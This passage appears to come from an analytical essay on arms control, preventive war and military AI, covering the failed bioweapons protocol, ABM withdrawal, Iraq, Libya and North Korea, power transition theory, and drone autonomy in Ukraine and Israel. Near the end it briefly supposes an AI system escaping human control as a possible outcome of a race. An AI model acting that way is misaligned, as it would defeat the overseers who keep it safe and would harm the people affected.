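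Personal and institutional interests best explain the timing, since the old programme was close to cancellation before Ovchinnikov and Smirnov pushed for a new one. But the evidence may exaggerate their role, because the witnesses were mostly scientists who knew more about other scientists than about the Politburo. The two men's case also depended on leaders who already feared American technology. The belief that the United States was cheating probably mattered more in justifying the programme than in starting it.

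The Soviet Union meanwhile broadly respected the SALT I limits on missile launchers, which satellites could count. This suggests that verification made a difference, although the limits also required much less of the Soviet military than giving up a whole class of weapons would have.

### The failed inspection protocol

Revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes increased support for inspections in the 1990s. After an expert group studied possible measures, the parties began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995. The chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a compromise text of about 200 pages in the spring of 2001. It would have required states to declare their main biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new international organization would have made routine visits to declared sites and investigated suspected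 violations.

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft protocol, even with amendments. He argued that it would not make cheating much easier to detect, because so many ordinary laboratories and factories could do weapons work and a country could hide illegal work at undeclared sites. He also said that visits would endanger biodefence secrets and the confidential information of drug and biotechnology companies. The American government also worried that other states would use the protocol to attack export controls on sensitive equipment.

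Mahley was in effect arguing that the inspections would miss too many violations and expose too much sensitive information. His doubts about detection were reasonable, since routine visits to declared plants might well have missed a programme as carefully disguised as Biopreparat. But the protocol would also have allowed investigations of undeclared sites, and many American allies thought that even imperfect checks would make cheating riskier. His concern about secrecy reflected how much the United States had to hide. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ production plant and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The government called this work defensive, and inspectors would have had to judge whether it was.

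In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year. They have not resumed negotiations on that text. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, whose subjects include verification. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. When the working group met in Geneva on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

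## American predominance and hidden weapons programmes, 1991–2014

When the United States rejected the inspection protocol for biological weapons in 2001, no other state was nearly as powerful. The Soviet Union had dissolved ten years earlier, and Russia's economy was about 3% the size of America's at market exchange rates. The United States could, at little risk to itself, press weak states to give up dangerous weapons. It also had less to gain from accepting limits on its own weapons.

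### The end of the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty allowed withdrawal if "extraordinary events" had endangered a party's supreme interests. In its note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited states and terrorist groups seeking weapons of mass destruction, and states developing long-range missiles. Bush said the hostility behind the treaty had disappeared along with the Soviet Union.

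In May 2001, Bush declared missile defence a priority in a speech that made withdrawal from the ABM Treaty likely, as Rusten (2010) notes in *U.S. Withdrawal from the Antiballistic Missile Treaty*. The attacks of 11 September later helped him make his case.

Russia could do little about the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. President Vladimir Putin said it did not threaten Russian security, and the White House welcomed this in its *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001). In March 2018, however, Putin presented a set of new strategic weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal, according to TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*. They included the Sarmat, a heavy missile that could approach the United States over the South Pole, a route American radars did not cover; the Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres at very high speed;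 a nuclear-powered cruise missile; and an undersea drone. Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* notes that the 2010 New START treaty would limit the Sarmat but that four of the other systems fell outside both New START and the INF Treaty.

It is hard to say how many of these weapons Russia would have built anyway. The Sarmat was due to replace an ageing Soviet missile, and the Avangard grew out of work that began in the 1980s. Malcolm Chalmers, a British defence analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'Now you will listen'* (2018), called Putin's address an election speech and noted that each country had been able to overwhelm the other's defences for decades. In 2018 the United States had 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, while Russia had more than 1,400 deployed strategic warheads. But even a small defence can weaken retaliation after a surprise attack, and without the treaty the American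 system had no agreed size limit.

Some American strategists reject the idea that missile defence drives the other side to build more missiles. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) quotes a senior Soviet military official who thought the ABM Treaty had allowed the Soviet Union to build a considerably larger arsenal than it otherwise would have. The treaty spared the Soviet Union an expensive contest in a field where the Americans were ahead, freeing money for missiles. This may well be true of the 1970s, but ending the treaty would not necessarily reverse the effect, because Russia chose to answer American defences with new ways around them, which probably cost less than matching them.

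Joseph Biden, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, worried more about China. According to the Acronym Institute, he warned that the withdrawal would probably lead China to build a much larger arsenal than it had planned, which would put pressure on India and Pakistan.

American predominance did not end arms control altogether. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed inspections. Russia was still roughly equal in those weapons, and the United States accepted limits on them, but it refused limits on missile defence, where it expected to lead. This pattern favours the view that parity makes cooperation possible, although Bush's party had disliked the ABM Treaty long before the Soviet collapse.

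### Iraq, Libya and North Korea

Three weak states with hostile relations with the United States took different paths in these years.

| | Weapons programme in early 2003 | Likely cost of attacking it | What the government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Inactive, though the United States believed otherwise | Low, judging by the Gulf War of 1991 | Obstructed inspectors for years, then let them return in late 2002 | American-led invasion in March 2003 |
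| Libya | Chemical weapons and a nuclear programme far from a bomb | Low | Gave up both programmes in December 2003 | End of most sanctions, then a revolt and NATO air strikes in 2011 |
| North Korea | Enough plutonium for perhaps one or two bombs | High, because its artillery could shell Seoul | Left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 | Heavy sanctions, but no attack |

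American policy gave Iraq little reason to cooperate, because Saddam Hussein could not be sure that disarming would end the pressure on him. Cramer, Hahn and colleagues recount that the United States maintained no-fly zones over the country, supported UN sanctions, launched occasional air strikes and, in 1998, passed a law making the overthrow of the Iraqi government official policy.

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gained more from disarming. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. He had wanted to escape sanctions since the 1990s. The invasion of Iraq may also have frightened him, and in October 2003 Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In 2011 Libyans rose against him, NATO aircraft attacked his forces, and rebels killed him in October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already said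 in March that the disarmament deal had been a way to leave Libya defenceless before attacking it.

There is no sign that the United States had planned this in 2003. But no American government could bind a later one, especially once Libya had nothing left to bargain with. This is the commitment problem again, except that here the weaker state would have had to trust the stronger one after making itself even weaker.

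Nuclear weapons are at most part of the reason that North Korea's government survived and Gaddafi's fell. Libya was years away from a working weapon, so Gaddafi gave up little protection by disarming, and he enjoyed more than seven years of better foreign relations afterwards. North Korea was hard to attack long before it tested a nuclear weapon. The Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019) describes two high-level meetings that the Clinton administration held in 1994 on whether to strike North Korea's nuclear sites. Clinton rejected a strike and made a deal instead. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, which were never finished. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

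### A model of hidden arming

The models of Fearon and Powell take a power shift as given, as when one economy outgrows another. Because buying or building a bomb is a choice, *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) instead models the shift as the delayed result of an investment, which leaves the rival time to attack before the shift occurs.

A simplified version without bargaining shows how this works. A weaker state decides whether to start a weapons programme, and loses k if it does. If nobody stops the programme, the weaker state gains Δ and the stronger state loses Δ. The stronger state detects a programme with probability τ and never detects one that does not exist. It can then attack, which ends any programme, but the stronger state loses cA and the weaker state loses cB. Suppose Δ is 2, k is 0.5, cA is 0.5 and cB is 1.

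If the stronger state can see everything, there is no war. It would attack any programme it found, because losing 0.5 is better than losing 2. The weaker state knows that arming would therefore leave it with a loss of 1.5 and no weapon, so it does not start. A larger Δ only makes the threat of attack more believable, so there is still no war. By contrast, when a shift comes from growth, a large enough one causes war even though both sides see it coming.

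Now suppose that a programme might escape notice. If the stronger state attacks only when it has proof, the weaker state gains by arming whenever

(1 − τ)Δ − τcB > k.

With these numbers, arming is worthwhile if the chance of detection is below 50%. At 40%, for example, the left side is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, which exceeds the programme's cost of 0.5. A state in this position may try to present its rival with a finished weapon.

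The stronger state can work this out too, so finding nothing does not reassure it much. It will want to attack without proof if it puts the chance that the weaker state is arming above cA/Δ, which is 25% here. But if it always attacked, the weaker state would save its money by not arming, and there would be nothing to attack. If it never attacked without proof, the weaker state would arm. The outcome is stable only when neither state can predict the other. The weaker state then arms just often enough to keep its rival undecided, and the stronger state attacks just often enough that arming brings no net gain.

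The table gives the results. The percentages are best read as frequencies across many similar disputes, because governments do not decide at random whether to go to war.

| Chance of detecting a programme (τ) | Stronger state's loss from war (cA) | Chance that the weaker state arms | Chance of attack if nothing is detected | Overall chance of attacking a state that is not arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
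| 50% or more | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 36% | 38% | 24% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 29% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 12% | 64% | 56% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Debs and Monteiro call an attack on a state that is not arming a mistaken preventive war. In the second and third rows, three out of four attacks without proof are mistaken. In the fourth row, where war is less damaging, the proportion rises to nine out of ten. The stronger state needs less suspicion to attack, so the weaker state arms less often, but an attack is more likely to hit a state with no programme. In the last row, war would harm the stronger state more than the weapon would, so it does not attack even with proof, and the weaker state can arm openly.

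### Was Iraq a mistaken war of this kind?

Debs and Monteiro apply their model to the invasion of Iraq. The attacks of September 2001 reduced the Bush administration's confidence that its intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time (a lower τ). They also made an Iraqi bomb look more dangerous, because Iraq might give one to terrorists (a higher Δ). The easy victory of 1991 suggested that another war would bring few losses. American predominance kept expected losses low and also raised the stakes, since a bomb would protect Saddam from a country that could otherwise remove him. The inspectors who returned in 2002 could not prove that Iraq had no programme, and the United States would accept nothing less than proof. An attack on North Korea would have brought far greater losses, and a North Korean bomb would have changed less because the United States already had few options there.

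The political scientist David Lake objected in an online debate, *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013), that there was hardly any uncertainty in Washington, because everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing forbidden weapons. If so, the United States acted on a false belief, whose origin the model does not explain, rather than gambling on a suspicion, as in the model. Lake also argued that Saddam did not give way, even when war was almost certain, because he wanted Iran, and perhaps Iraq's own Shia majority, to think he might still have the weapons.

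Debs and Monteiro replied that Saddam's need to address several audiences could not have been the decisive cause of the invasion, because he had been doing so for over a decade without one. They added that even if the United States had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no programme, fear of missing a later one might have been enough for war. If so, nothing the inspectors found could have prevented the invasion.

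William Spaniel, then a doctoral student, argues that inspections matter for more than what they find, because they also put the best sites out of use and so make arming more expensive. In the example above, with a 40% chance of detection, raising k from 0.5 to 0.8 would stop the weaker state from arming. Spaniel also argues that Saddam began to cooperate in February 2003, once 100,000 American troops had gathered in Kuwait. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, later recalled that his Iraqi counterparts had become "almost frantic" in handing over material. If poor information had been the problem, this was the time to negotiate, yet the United States invaded the next month. Debs and Monteiro reply that Blix wrote this in hindsight and that his reports to the UN at the time were much more ambiguous.

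Lake accuses the administration of counting only what it would take to remove Saddam and ignoring what it would take to govern Iraq afterwards. By the end of 2011 nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis had died there. An honest estimate might have put the war in the last row of the table. Washington Monthly adds that occupying Iraq and making it a democracy was part of the plan from the start, which a model about destroying a weapons programme does not explain. It also asks how Debs and Monteiro can think a strike on a few Iranian nuclear sites would not be worthwhile when, by their account, invading Iraq looked worthwhile. They had argued that some Iranian sites were deep underground or close to cities, and that the programme would continue after a strike. Their answer is reasonable, but it leaves the model's predictions heavily dependent on the losses and expense leaders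 expect from a war, which they can badly misjudge.

Scholars disagree more fundamentally over whether the weapons were the real reason for the invasion. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides historians and political scientists into two schools. One, which includes Melvyn Leffler and Robert Jervis, holds that the Bush administration sincerely feared Iraqi weapons and their possible use by terrorists. The other holds that the administration mainly wanted to preserve American dominance. Ahsan Butt, for instance, calls the invasion a "performative war", fought to restore a reputation for overwhelming strength after the attacks of September 2001. On this view, Iraq was a convenient target because it was weak and isolated and did not yet have the weapons in question.

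Both schools can explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, so the choice of target does not favour either. The sincere-fear school relies a good deal on interviews with former officials, who have an obvious interest in this version, but few people in any government at the time guessed that Iraq had so little. The American refusal to wait while inspections were improving fits Butt's account somewhat better. Most of the documents are still secret. The model therefore shows how a frightened but rational government could have started this war, and it may describe part of what happened, but the mechanism it describes has not been shown to be the main cause.

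Another assumption of the model is that an attack removes the threat, which Silverstone thinks is usually false. In his Carnegie Council interview he says that across 2,500 years of cases, preventive attacks have nearly always deepened the rivalry and left the attacker in more danger. The only two exceptions he found were Rome's destruction of Carthage and Israel's bombing of a Syrian nuclear site in 2007, after which Israel quietly let Syria pretend nothing had happened. He has more hope for covert sabotage, such as the Stuxnet computer virus, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges. His evidence cannot show how each rivalry would have gone without an attack, and some might have ended in war anyway.

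### Unequal power and preventive conflict

One case cannot show whether predominance makes such attacks more common. *Unfair fights* (Schub, 2017) tests this on a larger set of rivalries in which one state was pursuing nuclear weapons.

In the standard bargaining model, the size of the power shift that causes a war does not depend on how evenly matched the two sides are to begin with. Schub changes the model by assuming that a state loses less in fighting a weak opponent than a strong one, and that leaders dislike risk. The result of a war is more certain against a much weaker state than between equals. Both changes mean that a state far ahead of its rival will go to war over a smaller shift than one that is nearly level.

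A poster by Schub on the research covers 113 cases of states facing a rival's nuclear programme, and a separate set of 16 shifts between major powers. He measures relative power by military spending and uses a regression designed for rare events. The controls include whether the two states share a border, their types of government and how long the shift was expected to last. Moving from a fairly equal pair, Egypt and Iraq, to a very unequal one, the United States and Iraq, raises the estimated probability of preventive conflict by about 21 percentage points, from a baseline of 16%. The published article reaches the same conclusion about inequality.

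These figures warrant some caution. Schub notes that expected power shifts do not occur at random. A weak state may seek the bomb because a strong one already threatens it, so existing hostility could be causing both the programme and the attack. Debs and Monteiro's model suggests that when a strong state can reliably detect weapons programmes, its threats may stop them from starting, and the data would not include those cases. Military spending is also a crude measure of how damaging a war would be, since it would not have captured the artillery aimed at Seoul.

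Still, the finding is a real problem for the view that danger peaks as a laggard catches up. It suggests that danger peaks earlier, while the laggard is still weak enough to attack without heavy losses. The American atomic monopoly is not a clear counterexample, because the Soviet Union had a large army and was never weak in the way Iraq was.

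## China's rise and the turn to military AI, 2014–2026

Unlike any of the states that the United States tried to disarm after the Cold War, China might be able to replace it as the leading power. China's economy became the world's second largest in 2010, and by 2014 American defence officials were planning for a rival that could contest their lead in Asia. Schub's results suggest that preventive attacks are most likely against weak opponents, but according to power transition theory, an older school, the danger is greatest when a challenger has almost caught up.

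### Power transition theory

In *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A. F. K. Organski traced a state's power to the size of its population, the productivity of its economy and its government's ability to draw on both. Countries industrialize at different times, so a large country that industrializes late can rise quickly without conquest or new allies. Organski thought a major war was most likely when such a country came close to matching the dominant state and resented the international order that state had built. A country content with that order could overtake the dominant state peacefully, as the United States overtook Britain.

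Organski expected the challenger to start the war, whereas in Powell's model the declining state attacks. This is a weak point in Organski's theory, because a challenger still growing faster than its rival would usually do better to wait. In *The War Ledger* (1980), he and Jacek Kugler tested the theory on the leading powers between 1860 and 1975. They found major wars only where two states were roughly equal and one was overtaking the other, but five of those ten cases passed without war.

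In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin gave the dominant state a larger role. He argued that a great war leaves territory, rules and prestige arranged to suit the winner. Other economies then grow faster, partly because the winner's technology spreads to them, while the winner pays more and more to defend its position. The dominant state can respond by raising more money, giving up some commitments or fighting the challenger while it still expects to win.

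Graham Allison of Harvard made the idea famous as "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists his 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

The commentator Richard Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, objects that Allison's definitions are unclear, that he omits other causes of war and that his choice of cases is biased. The definitions are a problem because the case file counts the Habsburgs as the rising power in their wars with France, which began soon after 1519, but as the ruling power when the Ottomans attacked Hungary in 1526. The cases also differ in which side attacked. France, a ruling power, pushed its allies to invade Habsburg lands, while Sweden,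 a rising power, started a war with the Habsburgs itself in 1630. A count that combines such cases cannot show whether rising or declining states are more dangerous.

Sixteen cases are also too few to estimate the rate of war precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 93%. Hanania notes that Allison acknowledges his work might not withstand statistical scrutiny.

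Nuclear weapons are another reason to doubt that the 75% figure applies to China. Twelve of the 14 rivalries before the nuclear age ended in war, but neither of the two since then did (the United States against the Soviet Union, and Britain and France facing a reunified Germany). Two cases are weak evidence by themselves, but they fit Powell's point about very destructive wars.

Other scholars think the theory is wrong about which states start major wars. Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that dominant states start them when they expect a steep decline. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley, in *Danger Zone* (2022), worry more about rising powers whose growth stalls, such as Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941. Such a state has large ambitions and large forces but expects its chances to get worse. Brands and Beckley see China this way. Its growth has slowed from about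 10% a year in the 2000s to about 5%, and its population began to shrink in 2022.

Both arguments fit the commitment problem better than Organski's does, because they explain why the attacker would not wait. But they are hard to use for prediction, since nobody can be sure a country has peaked until years later. Chinese leaders may not think China has peaked.

### The case for a peaceful transition

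In *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026), T. V. Paul and three other political scientists expect the rivalry between the United States and China to stay short of a major war. They argue that nuclear deterrence makes such a war ruinous for both countries and that modern weapons favour the defender. They point out that the two countries compete mostly through tariffs, export controls and international institutions, and that smaller states are reluctant to join military blocs. They do not rule out a regional war, including one over Taiwan.

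Scholars disagree about how close China has come to the United States because they measure power differently. In 2024 the United States spent $997 billion on its military and China spent $314 billion. American output was $29.2 trillion and Chinese output $18.8 trillion at market exchange rates, but adjusted for China's lower prices, the Chinese economy has been the larger of the two since 2017. On Organski's view, the dangerous period may already have begun, but by Schub's measure, military spending, the two countries are still far from equal.

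The claim about defence is the least secure part of the argument. He and colleagues themselves recall that European leaders misjudged this in 1914. Governments act on what they believe about weapons, and few have tested their beliefs about AI in a war between major powers. He and colleagues also accept that their conclusion could change if one state alone held a foolproof offensive weapon. They think this unlikely in the near term because advanced technology spreads quickly, so their optimism depends partly on how fast AI spreads.

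### AI and the sources of national power

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) criticizes scholars for treating AI as a single capability or industry. It argues that AI acts on the sources of power that Organski identified. For example, AI could raise productivity, help a government tax and monitor its citizens, or make a shrinking workforce less of a handicap by doing people's work.

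The argument is conceptual, but simple arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose that, without a boost from AI, China's economy would grow by 4% a year and America's by 2%, starting from their 2024 sizes at market exchange rates. Suppose also that AI adds two percentage points to annual growth in one country, both or neither.

| Who gains from AI | Chinese growth | American growth | Years until China overtakes |
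|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | 2% | About 23 |
| Both | 6% | 4% | About 23 |
| China only | 6% | 2% | About 11.5 |
| United States only | 4% | 4% | Never |

If both countries gain equally, the date hardly changes. If only the United States gains, China stops catching up, and its leaders might conclude that their best years for pressing their claims are ending. AI could therefore change which country has reason to act early.

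### Leaders, followers and the spread of military AI

In 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, doubted that leading would be enough. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which have many uses, and argued that a new technology shifts military power only when armed forces reorganize to use it.

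In Horowitz's theory, two conditions determine how hard it is for a military to adopt a new way of fighting. The first is how much the equipment costs and whether companies are developing the same technology for ordinary customers. The second is how much the change disrupts the organization, especially the careers of its most senior people. Leading militaries often struggle with the second. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a source of spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. Horowitz saw a similar danger for the United States, whose military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could land on a carrier by itself. The navy instead bought a drone to refuel piloted planes.

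Horowitz described two ways in which military AI might spread. If it grew out of commercial products, many countries could copy it quickly and a lead would be worth little. If it needed secret military research or very expensive computing, only the richest states could keep up, and whoever moved first would gain more. He expected a security dilemma either way, because states would hurry to avoid falling behind in the first case and to secure a lasting lead in the second. Outsiders cannot count algorithms as they can count ships, so each state would also tend to assume the worst about its rivals.

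Since 2018, training the most capable models has become so expensive that a few American and Chinese companies dominate it. But as Horowitz noted, running a trained algorithm takes far less computing power than training one. A cheap chip can now recognize a vehicle from a drone's camera, and armies that could never train a leading model can buy such chips by the thousand. Horowitz confined his argument to AI that performs specific tasks. The general-purpose models that the Pentagon has since bought from commercial developers can help with planning, intelligence and software at once, which makes any lead in them more valuable.

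Jeffrey Ding's work concerns whole economies more than armies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), summarized on his *Research* page, he argues that the biggest gains come from general-purpose technologies such as electricity. These improve for decades, and they raise productivity across an economy only after many industries have adopted them. The country that benefits most is the one that trains large numbers of ordinary engineers to use them. Ding disputes the theory of leading sectors, which holds that a country pulls ahead by dominating a fast-growing new industry before others do. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, also identifies broad adoption as the book's central claim.

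In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding credits Britain's industrial revolution to the spread of iron machinery through the whole economy. This was slower than the growth of cotton mills, which are the usual explanation. Another of his cases is Japan in the 1980s. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* explains that Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, but the United States used computers in more places and had more people who could program them. Japan's failure to overtake the United States had other causes too, including the collapse of its property and share prices after 1990, so this case does not isolate the effect of adoption.

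The theory gives a less alarming picture of China than counts of patents or scientific papers do. Ding found in 2023 that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and he called the difference a "diffusion deficit". China's government has since made adoption a goal. In August 2025 it called for the use of AI devices and software agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Such targets may reward companies for installing AI that they hardly use.

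Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to war in *Engines of Power* (2021). Using electricity as their main case, they argue that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces broadly but after a delay, and favours those backed by a strong industrial base in that technology. This could favour either the United States, which leads in advanced software, or China, whose companies make most of the world's small commercial drones and many of their parts. Drones and parts matter more in a long war of attrition. The delay is also less certain for AI than it was for electricity, because AI can write software and help with research, and so may speed up its own adoption in a way that electric motors could not.

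### Washington and Beijing

The American turn to military AI began as an attempt to preserve a lead. In November 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the programme that became known as the Third Offset. The first two offsets were nuclear weapons in the 1950s, then stealth aircraft and precision weapons from the 1970s, which the United States used to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces. China and Russia had since acquired precision missiles that threatened American bases and carriers. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, wanted to restore the advantage with autonomous systems and closer teamwork between people and machines. Johnson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare*, attributes American military planning for AI in 2016 largely to the perceived challenge from China and Russia.

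China's AI plan followed in July 2017. It called AI a "major strategic opportunity" and aimed to lead the world in it by 2030. Most of the plan concerned the economy, but it also called for AI in military command and for closer ties between civilian and military research. Chinese strategists began to write about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps to find targets, choose plans and direct unmanned weapons. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), links this doctrine to China's goals of gaining an edge over the United States and having a "world-class military" by mid-century.

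A weaker military has good reason to back a new kind of warfare, because its rival's advantage in the old kind then matters less. Tirpitz benefited from the same effect when HMS Dreadnought made Britain's older battleships less valuable. But China would have wanted AI even without an American rival. CNAS also lists economic growth, social problems and the Communist Party's hold on power among China's reasons. Horowitz adds that autocrats who distrust their own people may like weapons that need fewer soldiers.

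Each side has tended to overestimate the other. American officials often assume that China's government can easily move commercial technology into its army, while Chinese analysts see a large American lead in doing so. Ding compared the two countries on shared research, technology, facilities and investment, and found China well behind. In September 2025 China paraded unmanned aircraft and large undersea drones through Beijing, which showed that it could build them but revealed little about how well its forces could use them.

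The Pentagon has had trouble buying autonomous weapons in quantity. In August 2023 it launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap ones within two years. Officials presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds. In January 2026 the War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, released a strategy with seven priority projects, including AI-powered swarms and software agents to help manage battles. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the United States had to win the competition for technological supremacy, according to Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI*.

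On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new headquarters for these weapons. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have a four-star commander and powers like those of a separate service. It would be the twelfth combatant command, a type of headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. If Congress does not give it, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers, according to the memo.

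The plan addresses the weakness that Horowitz described in 2018. Hegseth is also creating new career paths for specialists in autonomous weapons, so that officers can rise without first commanding a ship or flying a fighter. The existing services will keep a large role. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service is to set up its own component of the command. The army is also creating a separate command for future and autonomous systems. The services' involvement may help the new methods spread, or it may let each service protect the equipment it already prefers.

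Hegseth named the team preparing the command Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which a smaller English army with longbows beat a larger French one in armour, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the Hundred Years' War. The battle is an odd model for the United States, which has the world's largest military budget.

### Why Ukraine automates

The comparison fits Ukraine better. Russia has more than three times Ukraine's population and, for much of the war, has had far more artillery ammunition. Ukraine has made up part of the difference with small drones that carry explosives. Its defence ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones (which a pilot steers through a live video feed) in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Many cost a few hundred dollars and use ordinary commercial parts.

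These drones depend on a radio link, which Russian forces jam. The signal often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the drone flies low towards its target. One solution is to let the drone finish the attack alone. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and onboard software tracks its image until impact, even if the link breaks. This autonomy is limited, since a person still chooses the target.

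Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures depend heavily on conditions and come largely from people involved in the work, but even a smaller improvement would matter a great deal, for example if guidance added $100 to the price of a $500 drone.

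| | Hit rate | Drones and flights needed for 100 hits | Expense per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers throughout | 15% | 667 | $3,333 |
| Software steers at the end | 75% | 133 | $800 |

The number of flights matters as much to Ukraine as the money, because skilled pilots take time to train and Russian forces hunt them. An outnumbered army therefore gains more from automation than one that can easily replace its soldiers. But the shift to automation had only begun by the end of 2024. Bondar counted about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones among Ukraine's purchases that year, well under 1% of the total.

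Although Russia is the larger side, it has put target recognition on some of its drones. Both armies have used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam and needs no AI. Jamming therefore explains the demand for autonomy at least as well as Ukraine's shortage of soldiers does, and the shortage mainly makes the need more urgent.

The war also offers mixed evidence for the claim by He and colleagues that modern weapons favour defence. In support of the claim, cheap drones have made it very dangerous to gather tanks or troops for an attack along the front. But in June 2025 Ukraine used 117 drones, smuggled into Russia in trucks, to strike bombers at bases thousands of kilometres from the front, and some of those bombers could carry nuclear weapons. Cheap drones can thus strengthen a defender on the ground and still make a surprise attack on valuable forces more tempting.

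### Israel's shortage of analysts

Horowitz expected wealthy countries with small populations, such as Australia and Israel, to be keen buyers of military AI because it lets them replace people with money. Israel was already paying for systems to predict rocket launches and analyse video.

After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the Israeli army used AI on a much larger scale to help select targets in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. Its evidence came from six unnamed intelligence officers. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database analysts used to cross-check intelligence.

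Israel was far stronger than its opponent in Gaza, but if the officers' account is right, it had too few analysts to produce targets as fast as its aircraft could bomb them. A military with such an advantage may therefore automate as eagerly as a weaker one, and with less care if mistakes mostly harm the other side.

### Which incentives depend on relative position?

One way to separate the motives is to ask which would remain if no state feared that a rival would gain on it.

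| State | Motive that depends on relative position | Motive that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Keep a lead that China is eroding | Avoid spending expensive missiles on cheap targets, and risk fewer soldiers |
| China | Overtake a stronger military without matching all its older weapons | Economic growth and party control |
| Ukraine | Offset Russia's larger population and stocks | Get drones past jamming |
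| Israel | Make up for a small population | Process more intelligence than analysts can read |

The motives in the last column explain most of the demand for small drones. A mission statement in the November memo includes the goal of "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things worth more than the weapons used against them and would appeal to any army. If relations between Washington and Beijing improved, Ukraine would still need drones that survive jamming, and the parts would be no harder to buy.

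Relative position matters much more for the most advanced AI, where its lead gives the United States a reason to hurry. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on government review of new models. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and that "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". In June Trump signed a weaker version, which asked companies to submit powerful models voluntarily. He may have had other motives too, since his former AI adviser David Sacks opposed the order and AI companies had lobbied against regulation. But the fear of losing the lead gave these opponents an argument they could not have used if the United States had no close rival in AI.

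The two kinds of incentive call for different remedies. The United States and China could in principle agree to slow their competition over advanced models, because few others can build them. Such an agreement would not work for cheap autonomous weapons, which dozens of countries can make and several already use in war. Rules on those weapons would have to cover far more states and leave an outnumbered army some other way to defend itself.

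## Models of a race for a dangerous technology, 2013–2026

The United States and China will slow their competition over advanced AI only if each believes that caution serves it better than a lead. Since 2013, economists, political scientists and philosophers have built formal models of this choice. These differ from bargaining models of war because the harm comes from the technology rather than from fighting. A state that hurries may cause a disaster that also hits its rival, such as an accidental war or an AI system that escapes human control.

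### The first model

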